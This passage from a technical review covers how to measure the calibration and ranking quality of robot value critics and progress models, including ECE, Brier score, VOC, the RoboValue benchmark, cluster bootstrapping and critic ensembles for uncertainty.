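| Critic after relabelling | 0 | 0.178 | 0.79 |

The constant beats the critic on both ECE and Brier score. The same happens with real predictors. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting success from a VLA's internal activations on simulated LIBERO tasks. A constant equal to the average success rate had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.062 for the paper's own method. But the constant's AUROC for failures was 0.50, no better than chance, while the method's was 0.88. A low ECE is therefore a good sign only if the predictor also ranks successes above failures.

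ECE also doesn't show whether values are too high or too low. *EGT* (2026), a method that predicts whether a robot will complete a path, underestimated success in its lower bins and slightly overestimated it at the top, where it predicted certain success and 99.2% of paths succeeded. Within a bin, values that are too high can cancel values that are too low. ECE also weights bins by size, so it gives little weight to the rare low values that a failure monitor depends on. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), a paper on language models, therefore adds a version that weights all bins equally. It also has a "positive" Brier score that counts only overestimates, but this score requires a success rate for each state, measured by continuing many times from the same point. A robot usually provides only one outcome per state, and with a single outcome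 of 0 or 1, the score would treat every failure as an overestimate.

With few rollouts, ECE is above zero even for a perfect critic. If the true success rate in a bin is 0.5 and the bin holds ten rollouts, the observed rate differs from 0.5 by 0.12 on average. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, put the same number of trials in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins but does not remove this upward bias. van der Laan and Kallus remove it from the squared error by multiplying two differences: the observed target minus the prediction, and a smoothed estimate of the target minus the prediction. They fit the smoothed estimate without the observation being scored, so the noise in the two differences is independent and cancels on average. On robot data, the fit would have to leave out the whole rollout that contains the observation.

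Part of the Brier score depends on the task, so a lower score on one robot does not mean better calibration there. Huang and colleagues tested their method on a real Franka arm. The arm succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts to put a cup on a table, with a Brier score of 0.053, and in 43 of 53 attempts to put a duck into a cooker, with a score of 0.155. Yet ECE was worse for the cup, at 0.101 compared with 0.053 for the duck. Always predicting 0.96, the cup task's success rate, would have given a Brier score of 0.038 on that task, lower than the method's, though nobody could have known that rate in advance.

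Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, so it is useful when those mistakes are the main worry. For a failed attempt, the penalty is −ln(1 − v), which is 1.6 for a prediction of 0.80 and 4.6 for 0.99. The corresponding Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.98. Both measures apply only to success probabilities. For discounted returns, the mean squared difference between value and return replaces the Brier score.

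### Slope and intercept

Fitting a straight line, G ≈ a + b·V, to the data separates an offset from an error of scale. For a calibrated critic, the slope b is 1 and the intercept a is 0. In the cup example the slope is 1.34 and the intercept is −0.52, so a difference of 0.10 between two of the critic's values corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 in success. An error in the slope carries over into advantages, while a shared offset largely cancels. The intercept is harder to interpret because it describes a state with a value of 0, which the data may not contain. The average error is more useful, and here the critic's values are 0.275 too high on average.

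A slope below 1 means that the critic's values are too far apart. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) describes this as common among uncalibrated predictors of whether a camera-controlled system will stay safe. They underestimate chances below 0.5 and overestimate chances above 0.5. The average error can still be close to zero because these errors can cancel out.

The fitted line misses bends in the curve. For a firm grasp it gives 0.56, although the arm succeeds 50 times in 100. A badly calibrated critic can even have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 if its errors cancel. The direction of the fit also matters. Predicting values from returns gives a slope below 1 even for a calibrated critic, because single returns are noisy. For the relabelled critic in the table, this reversed slope is 0.27.

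When few attempts run to the end, van der Laan and Kallus's Bellman calibration error can serve as a partial check because it needs only single steps. But it can miss errors that would show up in a comparison with returns. In the earlier example of TD training on the new arm, all four values were 19% too high. This check would flag only "cup above the shelf", where the error starts, and miss the other three because each agrees with the value after it.

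### Why frames of one rollout are not independent

The frames of a 100-frame rollout are not 100 independent tests of the critic, because they all share one cup, one starting position and one outcome. If the cup slips, that single slip gives every earlier frame a return of 0.

Suppose the laboratory records 40 rollouts of 100 frames each, the critic gives a value of about 0.8 throughout, and half of the rollouts succeed. Treating the 4,000 frames as independent gives a 95% interval for the success rate of 0.485 to 0.515. Treating the rollouts as independent gives 0.35 to 0.65, which is almost ten times as wide. Recording at a higher frame rate would narrow the first interval further, even though it adds no rollouts.

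Counting every frame also gives long rollouts more weight. If the 20 successes take 100 frames each and the 20 failures run to a limit of 300, only a quarter of the frames come from successes. That weighting is right for judging the critic at a random moment, but to measure how often the arm succeeds once the critic first reaches 0.8, each rollout should count once. Zollo and Zemel mostly use one prediction per trial, made before the first action, which avoids the problem but doesn't test predictions from later in the trial.

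An analyst can keep all the frames and still get valid confidence intervals by resampling whole rollouts, a method called the cluster bootstrap. The analyst draws 40 rollouts at random with replacement from the original 40, keeps every frame of each one drawn, and recomputes the slope or the average return in each bin. After repeating this a few thousand times, the analyst takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This works less well for ECE, because resampling adds noise to each bin, which raises the ECE.

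Rollouts may not be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists shared setups, operators and continuous operation as reasons why robot trials can be correlated. If the laboratory remounts the camera each morning, rollouts from one day share that day's camera error, and the analyst should resample days rather than single rollouts. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark in which each job starts from whatever the last one left behind, treats the whole run of jobs as the unit for the same reason. It also warns that such methods can be unreliable when there are few runs. Three days of testing, for example, can be resampled in only ten ways. Chen's intervals for RoboJev come from resampling single attempts, so they do not account for correlation within each of the eight new domains or for how results would differ in a ninth.

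### How many rollouts are enough

For a success rate from independent rollouts, the Wilson interval works better than the usual plus-or-minus formula when numbers are small. With k successes in n rollouts, p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose the critic predicts a 0.8 chance of success for a firm grasp in 40 rollouts, and 20 of them succeed. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 0.352 to 0.648, which excludes 0.8. If the true rate were 0.8, 20 or fewer successes would occur about twice in 100,000 tests. But the critic could be too high by anything from 0.15 to 0.45. An engineer who wants the robot to stop when its chance of success falls below 0.4 would still not know whether it should stop at a firm grasp, because the interval includes rates on both sides of 0.4.

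The Wilson interval in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) also gives a sensible range when all or none of the rollouts succeed. If ten out of ten succeed, it runs from 0.72 to 1.00, while the bootstrap gives an interval of 1 to 1 because every resample contains only successes.

When a critic's error is large, detecting it takes far fewer rollouts than estimating its size. The table gives the approximate number of rollouts needed for an 80% chance of rejecting a value of 0.8, using a test that rejects a correct value 5% of the time.

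| True success rate | Rollouts needed to reject 0.8 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 36 |
| 0.70 | 137 |
| 0.75 | 528 |

When a robot's success rate is near 0.5, an estimate of it has an uncertainty of about ±0.30 with 10 attempts and ±0.10 with 100, according to *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, also arrives at about 100 real rollouts for each reported rate. It mentions a Toyota Research Institute team that settled on 50 rollouts on hardware and 200 in simulation.

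These numbers apply to each bin, and the bins for late stages fill slowly. On the new arm, only one in five attempts that start beside the cup reaches a firm grasp, so observing 40 firm grasps would take about 200 attempts. Placing the cup in the gripper by hand would be quicker, but those grasps may be better than the ones the policy makes.

Comparing success rates on two arms takes even more data, because both rates are uncertain. According to *Physical AI*, telling a rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 requires about 356 independent trials on each arm. With fewer trials, the worse policy can come out ahead. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17, which leaves an 11% chance that the second is actually better.

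Recomputing the interval after every rollout and stopping as soon as it excludes 0.8 raises the rate of false alarms, because each check is another opportunity for the interval to exclude 0.8 by chance. Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. *Physical AI* cites one for comparing policies that needs up to 32% fewer trials, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes other than success and failure. A laboratory without such a test should set the number of rollouts beforehand.

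### Measuring whether the order is right

Much robotics work reports only ranking measures, sometimes calling them calibration. For instance, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) assesses calibration by the rank correlation between a policy's uncertainty and its success rate. A good result means the policy is less certain on tasks it does worse, but it does not show what probability of success a given uncertainty score corresponds to.

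The most common measure for progress models is value-order correlation (VOC), introduced in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024). It is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames in a successful recording. With N frames and no ties, it equals 1 − 6·Σd²/(N(N² − 1)), where d is the difference between a frame's rank by value and its rank by time. A VOC of 1 means the value rises from each frame to the next.

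A model can achieve this without observing the task. In the successful attempt below, the cup slips once and the robot picks it up again.

| Frame | What happens | Model that counts time | Critic that reads the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gripper approaches | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Gripper holds the cup | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Cup slips | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Gripper holds it again | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Cup stands on the shelf | 1.0 | 0.9 |

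The time counter has a VOC of 1. The critic correctly lowers its value when the cup slips, which swaps two ranks and reduces its VOC to 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* raises the same objection, and replaces time with a reference that falls during mistakes when evaluating predictions.

Trained models can use several clues to track time. *RynnValue* notes that a model with several input frames can use a frame's position in the sequence and the regular gap between frames. A model can also extend the trend of its own earlier values. All of these clues remain available on a new robot even if the model can no longer interpret the images, so VOC may stay high when the values are meaningless.

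Playing the recording backwards reveals whether a model is only counting time. The task now comes undone as time passes, so a time counter has a VOC of −1 against the frames' original order. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a general-purpose Google model whose VOC in one comparison was 0.80 forwards and 0.50 in reverse. RoboValue includes a similar test that plays each recording forwards and then backwards.

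VOC compares moments within one attempt, while success accuracy, as Liu and colleagues define it for RoboValue, compares different attempts. They average the values over the last 2% of each attempt, pair every success with every failure on the same task in the same setting, and calculate the share of pairs in which the success has the higher average. If two successes end at 0.9 and 0.7, and three failures at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, five of the six pairs are in the right order and the accuracy is 0.83. A counter that always ends at 1 gets an accuracy of 0, because ties do not count as correct.

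Both measures ignore the size of the values. Success accuracy also never pairs attempts from different settings, so a laboratory that wants to rank pooled data should compute it across arms as well. Neither measure tests whether the critic can choose between two actions from the same position. Testing that requires returning the robot to that position and trying both actions.

### Why results need splitting by robot, scene and failure

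Pooling data across robots or scenes can make a critic look calibrated when it is miscalibrated on each one. The earlier critic that gave 0.65 to a view shared by a strong and a weak gripper would have a pooled ECE of 0, although its value is 0.15 too low for the strong gripper and 0.15 too high for the weak one. Errors from two scenes can also cancel if the lamp in one raises the critic's values and the lamp in the other lowers them.

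Calibration is meaningless within a group of failures because every outcome is 0, but success accuracy can still be computed separately for each type of failure. Suppose the new arm fails 20 times. In 16 of these failures it drops the cup, and the critic always ranks these attempts below successes. In the other four it leaves the cup lying on its side on the shelf, and the critic always ranks these above successes. The overall accuracy is 0.80, but the accuracy for fallen cups is 0. If half of another arm's failures were fallen cups and the rest were drops, the overall accuracy would be 0.50 with the same critic.

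Each split reduces the number of rollouts per group. Two arms, three scenes and four bins make 24 groups, which need 2,400 rollouts at 100 per group. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) had 12 to 14 successful real-robot rollouts for calibration in each run, too few to certify any of its targets for early detection and false alarms in at least half of the runs. A laboratory with a limited budget can drop the bins and report only the average error for each arm and scene. If results vary more between sites than between repeated attempts, adding sites is more informative than adding rollouts at one site.

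Readers of a published error for a new setting should also check whether the researchers first refitted the predictor there. Huang and colleagues report an ECE of about 0.03 for the policy OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the set of altered LIBERO tasks, after fitting the predictor's output to labelled rollouts from those tasks. Chen did not refit RoboJev, and its ECE rose from 0.032 on the familiar arm to 0.148 in new laboratories and on new robots, where it often gave probabilities below the actual success rate. Someone who reuses a critic unchanged should expect an error like RoboJev's. Someone who refits it first needs to measure the error on rollouts that the fit did not use.

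## What tests on new robots and new scenes have found

Liu and colleagues built RoboValue to test robotic value models on new robots and, separately, in new scenes. The benchmark covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 on real hardware, and its test set contains 2,792 recorded attempts. Most of its measures depend on the order of a model's values, and some on the relative size of changes in those values, but none compares a value with a measured chance of success. The results can therefore show whether a model still separates good situations from bad ones in a new setting, but not whether an output of 0.8 still means an 80% chance of success.

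### How the robots and scenes differ

In simulation, the standard robot is a two-armed ARX and the new one is a pair of UR5e arms. On real hardware, the standard robot is AgiBot's Genie02 and the new one is an ARX. To change the scene, the researchers kept the standard robot and altered its surroundings. In simulation, they drew table and floor surfaces from 500 materials, picked one of 13 lighting arrangements and added up to 20 irrelevant objects. In the real scenes, they used two combinations of tablecloth and lighting, with two to four stray objects on the table.

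In every recording, people operated the robots with handheld virtual-reality controllers and staged the failures. In one task, one arm holds a pen holder while the other fills it with four pens. The operators made deliberate errors, such as dropping the second pen, and then carried on, fixed the mistake, or tried to fix it and failed. Because a person chose the movements, a new tablecloth could not lower the true value by making a policy perform worse, as it can when the robot acts on its own. A lower score in the new scene comes from how the model processes the images, or from differences between the recordings.

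The researchers tested 17 models without any example of the task (zero-shot) and seven with one demonstration per task (one-shot), always from the standard setting. For ProcVLM-2B, a progress model, they trained a small set of extra weights on the demonstration. Robo-Dopamine and VLAC, which estimate progress by comparing pairs of images, used it as a reference. No model received data from the new robot or scene before the test.

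### Separating progress from elapsed time

A model can pass the value-order correlation (VOC) test by counting time, so RoboValue adds two more tests. One of them, Cycle-VOC, plays a recording of a successful attempt forwards and then backwards as one continuous video. A model that uses earlier frames still has the forward half in its input during the backward half. The score is the average of two rank correlations, which measure how consistently the model's values rise in the forward half and fall in the backward half. A model that follows the state of the task gets 1 on both halves and scores 1, while a model that only counts time gets 1 and −1 and scores 0.

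TOPReward-32B shows why the test is useful. Its score is the log-probability that a general vision-language model assigns to "True" when judging whether the task is complete. Its VOC, multiplied by 100, is 93.6 in the standard setting, but its Cycle-VOC on the same scale is only 25.3. If the forward half of the cycle also scored 93.6, the backward half must have scored about −43, which would mean that the model's values mostly kept rising while the task was being undone.

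Memory-VOC measures VOC on tasks in which the same view recurs after the robot has made more progress. In one, the robot opens three drawers and then closes them, so the last frame looks like the first. In another, it presses a button five times and returns to the same waiting position after each press. LIV scores 1.5 because it compares a single image with the instruction, and one image doesn't show how many presses came before.

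A time counter scores 100 on Memory-VOC, so a high score there is good evidence only when the Cycle-VOC score is also high. TOPReward-32B's 90.7 on Memory-VOC may come from values that rise whatever happens. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scores 89.8 on Memory-VOC and 96.2 on Cycle-VOC, a combination that a time counter cannot achieve. It was prompted to keep credit for finished work and remove it if the work was undone, so the result might not hold with a different prompt. RoboMeter-4B, a progress model trained on many robots, responds well to reversal, scoring 89.4, but scores only 2.4 on Memory-VOC.

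### The scores side by side

The table compares several models in the three settings. Success accuracy measures how often a successful attempt ends with a higher value than a failed one. Flora is a model from NVIDIA that rates how much of a task a robot has completed.

| Measure | Model | Standard setting | New robot | New scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success accuracy | ProcVLM-2B, one-shot | 83.0 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
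| | Robo-Dopamine-3B, one-shot | 73.8 | 80.5 | 61.7 |
| | RoboMeter-4B | 81.3 | 85.4 | 79.1 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| VOC | ProcVLM-2B, one-shot | 91.4 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| | TOPReward-8B | 81.5 | 89.8 | 63.9 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.5 | 98.6 | 97.4 |
| Cycle-VOC | ProcVLM-2B, one-shot | 91.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 |
| | TOPReward-8B | 38.8 | 43.4 | 25.0 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.2 | 96.5 | 92.5 |
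| Memory-VOC | GPT-6.1 Sol | 89.8 | 78.0 | 88.7 |
| | Flora | 90.5 | 81.9 | 93.7 |
| | TOPReward-8B | 39.1 | 81.1 | 18.4 |

Models usually did worse in a new scene than on a new robot. Success accuracy was lower in the new scene for 22 of the 24 model set-ups, and the average gap across all 24 was 7 points. VOC was lower in the new scene for 21 set-ups and Cycle-VOC for 23. Compared with the standard setting, average success accuracy fell by about 4 points in the new scene and rose by almost 3 on the new robot.

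GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora lost less than two points of success accuracy in the new scene, while Robo-Dopamine-3B lost 12. TOPReward-8B had the largest gap in VOC between the new robot and the new scene, at 26 points. Its Cycle-VOC was low everywhere, so its VOC of 89.8 on the new robot may come more from steadily rising values than from a good reading of the task.

Memory-VOC doesn't follow the pattern. It was higher in the new scene than on the new robot for 13 of the 24 models, and GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost 12 points on the new robot but only one in the new scene. A model has to recognise each button press to count it, which may be harder when an unfamiliar arm is pressing. But the score covers only eight tasks, and the two simulated ones each account for a quarter of the total because simulation and reality have equal weight.

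### What one demonstration carries over

Success accuracy and VOC fell for all seven one-shot models in the new scene. The demonstration still helped ProcVLM-2B there. It raised the model's success accuracy by 17 points both in the new scene and on the new robot, compared with 21 points in the standard setting, from 62.2 to 83.0. However, it lowered the model's score for naming the step in progress in the new scene from 24.5 to 18.1.

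Robo-Dopamine's formula suggests one way in which an old demonstration can distort values:

v = [d(start, now) + 1 + d(goal, now) + r] / 3

Here d is the model's estimate of the progress from one state to another, negative if the task has gone backwards, and r is the sum of the small changes along the attempt. The goal image comes from the demonstration. When the task is complete, d(start, now) and r should be 1 and d(goal, now) should be 0, which gives a value of 1. If a new tablecloth made every state look 0.3 further from the goal image, each value would fall by 0.1 and a completed task would score 0.9. The order of the values would stay the same, so none of RoboValue's ranking scores would change, but a rule that accepts attempts above 0.95 would reject every successful attempt.

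A model can also achieve good ranking on a new robot without using the instruction. RoboValue tests for this by pairing a recording of a successful attempt with the correct instruction and with four altered ones, such as "beside the rack" instead of "into the rack". In the standard setting, Robo-Dopamine-3B predicted the largest gain for the correct instruction in only 3% of attempts, and more than half of its comparisons were ties. It seems to rely on the demonstration to identify the goal, so its success accuracy of 80.5 on the new robot would be little help to a laboratory that reused the demonstration with a different instruction.

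### Failures and small changes in value

Models that rank finished attempts well can still be poor at detecting when an attempt goes wrong. RoboValue treats the peak before a model's largest drop in value as the model's estimate of when the failure began, and measures the error as a share of the attempt's length. RoboMeter-4B's average error was 29.8% in the standard setting, 35.1% on the new robot and 30.4% in the new scene. Random numbers gave errors between 31% and 32%, so RoboMeter did worse than chance on the new robot despite a success accuracy of 85.4. Flora's errors were lower, at 25.5%, 24.6% and 27.4% in the same order.

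Value stability also matters to anyone who trains a policy on differences between values. It is the net change in value over a successful attempt, divided by the total movement up and down, then multiplied by the share of time in which the value changed. All seven one-shot models scored lower on the new robot and in the new scene.

ProcVLM-2B's stability fell from 0.18 in the standard setting to 0.12 both on the new robot and in the new scenes. If its values changed at every step, they moved a total of about 5.5 units for each unit of net gain in the standard setting and about 8 units in the new ones. A policy trained on the changes between successive values would therefore be trained on more false setbacks and false gains. Part of the fall on the new robot could come from timing, because RoboValue samples five values a second, so slower recordings contain more samples over which small fluctuations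 can add up.

### Why the scores may understate the effect of a new robot

Eighteen of the 24 models had higher success accuracy on the new robot than in the standard setting. Differences between the recordings are a more plausible explanation than the unfamiliar robot itself, which is unlikely to have made the task easier to judge for so many models.

For the pen task, the standard set contains 70 successes and 30 failures. Some successes include a corrected mistake or an unusual pen order, and half of the failures include an unsuccessful correction. The new-robot set contains 10 ordinary successes and 10 failures in which the operator made no correction. The new-scene set has the same mix, so comparing these two sets is fairer than comparing either with the standard set.

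In the pen task, success accuracy also compares fewer pairs in the new settings, with 100 in each and 2,100 in the standard setting. A baseline that outputs random numbers should score about 50 on this measure, but averaged over the tasks it scored 52.3 in the standard setting, 41.9 on the new robot and 51.3 in the new scene. Differences of a few points between settings are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

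The "new" robot may not be new to many of the models, since RoboMeter, Flora and RynnValue trained on recordings of many robots. A zero-shot model never trained on RoboValue's standard setting, so the standard and new robots are just two test conditions for it. Only the one-shot tests give a model an example on one robot and then switch to another, and even those models had earlier training on other data. The ARX is the standard robot in simulation but the new robot in reality.

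The largest gap is that RoboValue doesn't test how a new robot changes the chance of success. Its operators decided which attempts would fail, so the share of failures doesn't measure how reliable the arm is. Success accuracy also uses the last moments of an attempt, when the outcome is usually visible. A pen in its holder means success whichever arm put it there. The arm matters earlier in the attempt, because it affects how often a firm grasp leads to success.

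RoboValue also can't detect values that are too high throughout, as in the cup example, because there is no policy whose success rate could serve as the true value. The models it tests also keep their own scales, with RynnValue outputting the negative of the seconds remaining and several others using a scale from 0 to 1.

### When the value depends on a predicted future

Some robots choose actions by predicting each one's outcome. An action-conditioned world model generates a video of the expected result, and a critic scores the generated frames. On a new robot, the video can be wrong even if the critic would have scored the real outcome correctly.

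In *XEWorld*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such video predictions on robots absent from training. They rendered five two-armed robots doing the same 25 tasks in a simulator. For each task and starting scene, they changed only the robot and kept the objects, lighting and camera identical, which avoids the mismatch between recordings in RoboValue. They trained a world model on three robots and tested it on the other two, a Franka Panda and a Piper.

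The predictions depended strongly on how the model received the robot's commands. When it received joint angles as numbers, it often produced arms that warped or dissolved when they touched an object. The researchers then converted the commands into optical flow, an image that shows how each part of the arm should move across the picture. In frames 320 pixels wide, the average position error for points on the robot fell from 39.1 to 12.5 pixels for the Piper and from 32.4 to 21.6 for the Franka.

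Predicting the arm's appearance more accurately did not always improve predictions of the task. With optical flow, the average error in object positions fell from 15.4 to 8.7 pixels for the Piper, but rose from 15.4 to 16.1 for the Franka. A critic's score for the predicted frames should depend on whether the cup reaches the shelf, so errors in object positions probably matter more than errors in the arm's appearance. Chen and colleagues did not test a critic, so the effect on values is an inference.

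The two test robots differ about equally from the other robots in the space their arms can reach, but by the researchers' measure the Franka looks about twice as different as the other test robot. Across the five robots, prediction error rose with visual difference and had only a weak, unstable relationship with difference in reach. RoboValue's larger losses in new scenes also suggest that appearance strongly affects models that work from images. Neither result means that mechanical differences matter less to the true value.

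Giving the world model pictures of the new robot helped only slightly. One reference image reduced a measure of visual error around the robot by 8% for the Franka and 7% for the Piper. Nine views or a short clip of the moving joints added almost nothing. A rendering of the robot in the correct pose for every frame reduced the error by about half. Training on a few demonstrations of the new robot also restored its appearance, but worsened predictions for the robots the model had already been trained on. A laboratory that adapts a world model this way would therefore do better to keep the original version for the old arm.

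### An earlier comparison of predicted and true reward

Wang, Fang and Hager (2024), in *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, examined the size of predictions after a change of scene, but for reward, the score for a single step, rather than value. Their network learned to predict reward from an image and an action in simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They showed it the same states with the original background and with a distracting video behind the figure. The true reward was the same both times, so any difference in the predictions came from the change of background.

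With the video background, the predictions had larger errors and were more conservative. The researchers described the change as roughly linear, with a positive slope k and an offset b:

r̂ = k·r + b

A flatter line like this doesn't prove that the predictions have the wrong scale. The researchers fitted predicted reward as a function of true reward, and a fit in that direction can give a slope below 1 even when the predictor is calibrated. The video may have obscured details that the network needed, as well as shifting its outputs.

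If the linear relation held exactly, it would also determine the error in the return. Over T steps, the predicted return would be:

Ĝ = k·G + b·(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With a discount of 0.99, an offset of 0.05 per step adds almost 5 to the return over a long attempt. Wang and colleagues state that a linear change with positive slope leaves the best policy unchanged. This holds when every attempt lasts equally long, but may not when an attempt ends on success.

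Suppose the slope is 0.7, the offset is 0.05 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the only true reward is a 1 on success. An arm that succeeds after 50 steps gets a predicted return of about 2.4, most of it from the offset. An arm that fails and keeps moving for 300 steps gets about 4.8. Training on these predictions would favour failure, even though the line relating predicted to true reward slopes upwards.

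The researchers also used the predictions to continue training the robot's policy in the changed scene, where it received no true reward. This method performed best of those they compared in 10 of 12 simulated tests. In a pole-balancing task with a difficult video background, the total reward rose from 303 to 860. In a running task with the same kind of background, it fell from 171 to 154, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On a real UR5 arm that had to reach a red disc, the success rate rose from 52% to 68%, measured over 25 attempts. The researchers warn that large errors in predicted reward can make a policy worse than it would be without further training, and they leave detecting such cases to later work.

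### Direct measurements on new bodies

None of these three studies measures the calibration error of a trained V or Q before and after a change of robot. RoboJev's calibration worsened in new laboratories and on new robots, but it evaluates finished attempts rather than predicting their outcomes. More direct measurements exist for walking robots.

*MorFiC* (2026) evaluates critics on four-legged robots outside the training set, including AlienGo, B1, Cheetah and ANYmal-C. Its main measure is explained variance, which in its usual form is:

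1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

An explained variance of 1 means that the values account for all the variation in returns, but adding the same amount to every value leaves the score unchanged. In the cup example, the laboratory's critic has nearly the same explained variance on the new arm as the corrected critic (0.25 compared with 0.27), even though its values are 0.275 too high on average. *MorFiC* therefore also reports the average bias and the size of the value errors, both normalised.

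Its fourth measure is how often the critic's advantage has the same sign as the advantage calculated from observed returns. The sign matters when training treats positive and negative advantages differently. Agreement can be high even if the values are badly calibrated. In the cup example, the critic estimates the gain from lifting a firmly held cup to the shelf at 0.15 instead of 0.30, but the sign is still correct.

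Some existing methods made certain new robots walk reasonably well even though their critics had large biases and errors. Good performance on a new body is therefore weak evidence that the critic's values are accurate. Giving the critic a description of the robot's body did not consistently correct these errors when the network added the description to its internal features. Using the description to multiply those features worked better, and generally gave much lower value errors than the existing methods.

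*Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a critic to search for better robot designs. The researchers gradually exaggerated the designs it found and compared the critic's predicted value with the return. Predicted value tracked return until the scaling factor reached about 2 to 5, depending on the robot. Beyond that point, return began to collapse while the critic still predicted high values.

The critic did better on designs that the search had not selected. For three random designs per robot, both its values and the actual returns declined smoothly as the designs moved further from the original body. But when the search could move freely, returns collapsed after 10 to 20 rounds while the predicted value kept rising. A laboratory that buys a new arm for reasons other than a high predicted value is closer to the random case, although the new arm may differ from the old one far more than any design in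 that test.

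## Uncertainty from the disagreement of several critics

A single critic can output 0.80 for a firm grasp whether its training data held thousands of similar images or none. The critics in an ensemble, all trained on the same task, tend to disagree more where the training data don't determine the answer, so the spread of their outputs can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. On a new robot or in a new scene, however, the critics can all make the same mistake, and the spread then stays small even though the error is large.

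### From several values to one cautious value

The basic procedure takes four steps:

1. Create K critics with different random starting weights.
2. Train each one on the recorded data, or on its own random sample of the data.
3. For a given state and action, compute all K values, their mean m and their standard deviation σ.
4. Act on a cautious value instead of the mean.

The cautious value is usually a lower bound, m − β·σ, where m is the mean of the critics' estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and the engineer chooses β. Suppose a grasp from the left has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, while a grasp from the right has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.10. With β = 1, the lower bounds are 0.68 and 0.65, so the robot grasps from the left. Using the lower bound helps the robot avoid actions with overestimated values. Conservative training losses serve the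 same purpose without an ensemble.

The critics often differ only in their starting weights. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) build their ensembles this way in *Why So Pessimistic?* and train the policy on the lower bound.

The other common choice is the smallest of the K values. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, show that this amounts to a lower bound whose β depends on K. If the values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected minimum is approximately:

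m − Φ⁻¹((K − π/8) / (K − π/4 + 1)) · σ

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and π is the number 3.14, not the policy. The minimum lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean with five critics, 1.6 with ten and 3.0 with 500. Adding critics therefore makes the minimum more pessimistic even if the uncertainty stays the same. With a lower bound, an engineer can set the caution and the number of critics separately.

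Critics disagree more about unfamiliar actions. An and colleagues trained ten critics on recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and found that throughout training the critics disagreed more about random actions than about the recorded ones. But the states came from the recordings in both cases, so this comparison provides little evidence about unfamiliar images or a different body.

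### Shared and independent training targets

In TD learning, each critic needs a prediction of the next value for its target. With independent targets, critic i uses its own prediction:

y_i = r + γ·Q_i(s′, a′)

With shared targets, every critic trains towards the same cautious number, such as:

y = r + γ·min_j Q_j(s′, a′)

The choice changes what disagreement between critics means. In the cup example, a firm grasp on the new arm gets the cup above the shelf 62.5% of the time, and otherwise the cup drops. Suppose γ is 1, five critics differ about the value of "cup above the shelf", and each fits its target for "firm grasp" exactly. The shared target below is the mean minus one deviation.

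| | Cup above the shelf | Firm grasp, independent targets | Firm grasp, shared target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critic 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Critic 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Critic 3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Critic 4 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Critic 5 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Deviation | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |

Both methods give a firm grasp a lower bound of 0.44. With independent targets, the deviation of 0.06 at the earlier stage reflects uncertainty about the later one. With a shared target, that uncertainty has already lowered the mean, and the deviation is zero. Someone relying on the deviation as a warning would then wrongly conclude that the value of the firm grasp is certain. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of target an ensemble was trained on before using its deviation.

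Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a related result in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose one state always leads to a second state whose value is uncertain. If training fits the first state's value to the second's by squared error and treats the two values as independent random quantities, the first state's value ends up with no uncertainty. The paper's method therefore gives each critic its own target.

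With shared targets, a penalty for uncertainty can also raise some value estimates. A network extrapolates from the values it has fitted, and some of the weights in that extrapolation can be negative. Suppose it estimates the value of state A as twice the value of B minus the value of C. If the penalty in the shared target lowers B by 0.02 and C by 0.10, the estimate for A rises by 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. With independent targets, the ensemble computes its deviation after the extrapolation. A deviation is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise the value.

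Ghasemipour and colleagues prove this for infinitely wide networks. They also simulated small random problems with linear critics to check that the reversal does not require an unusual case. The shared penalty raised at least one value in 221 of 1,000 runs.

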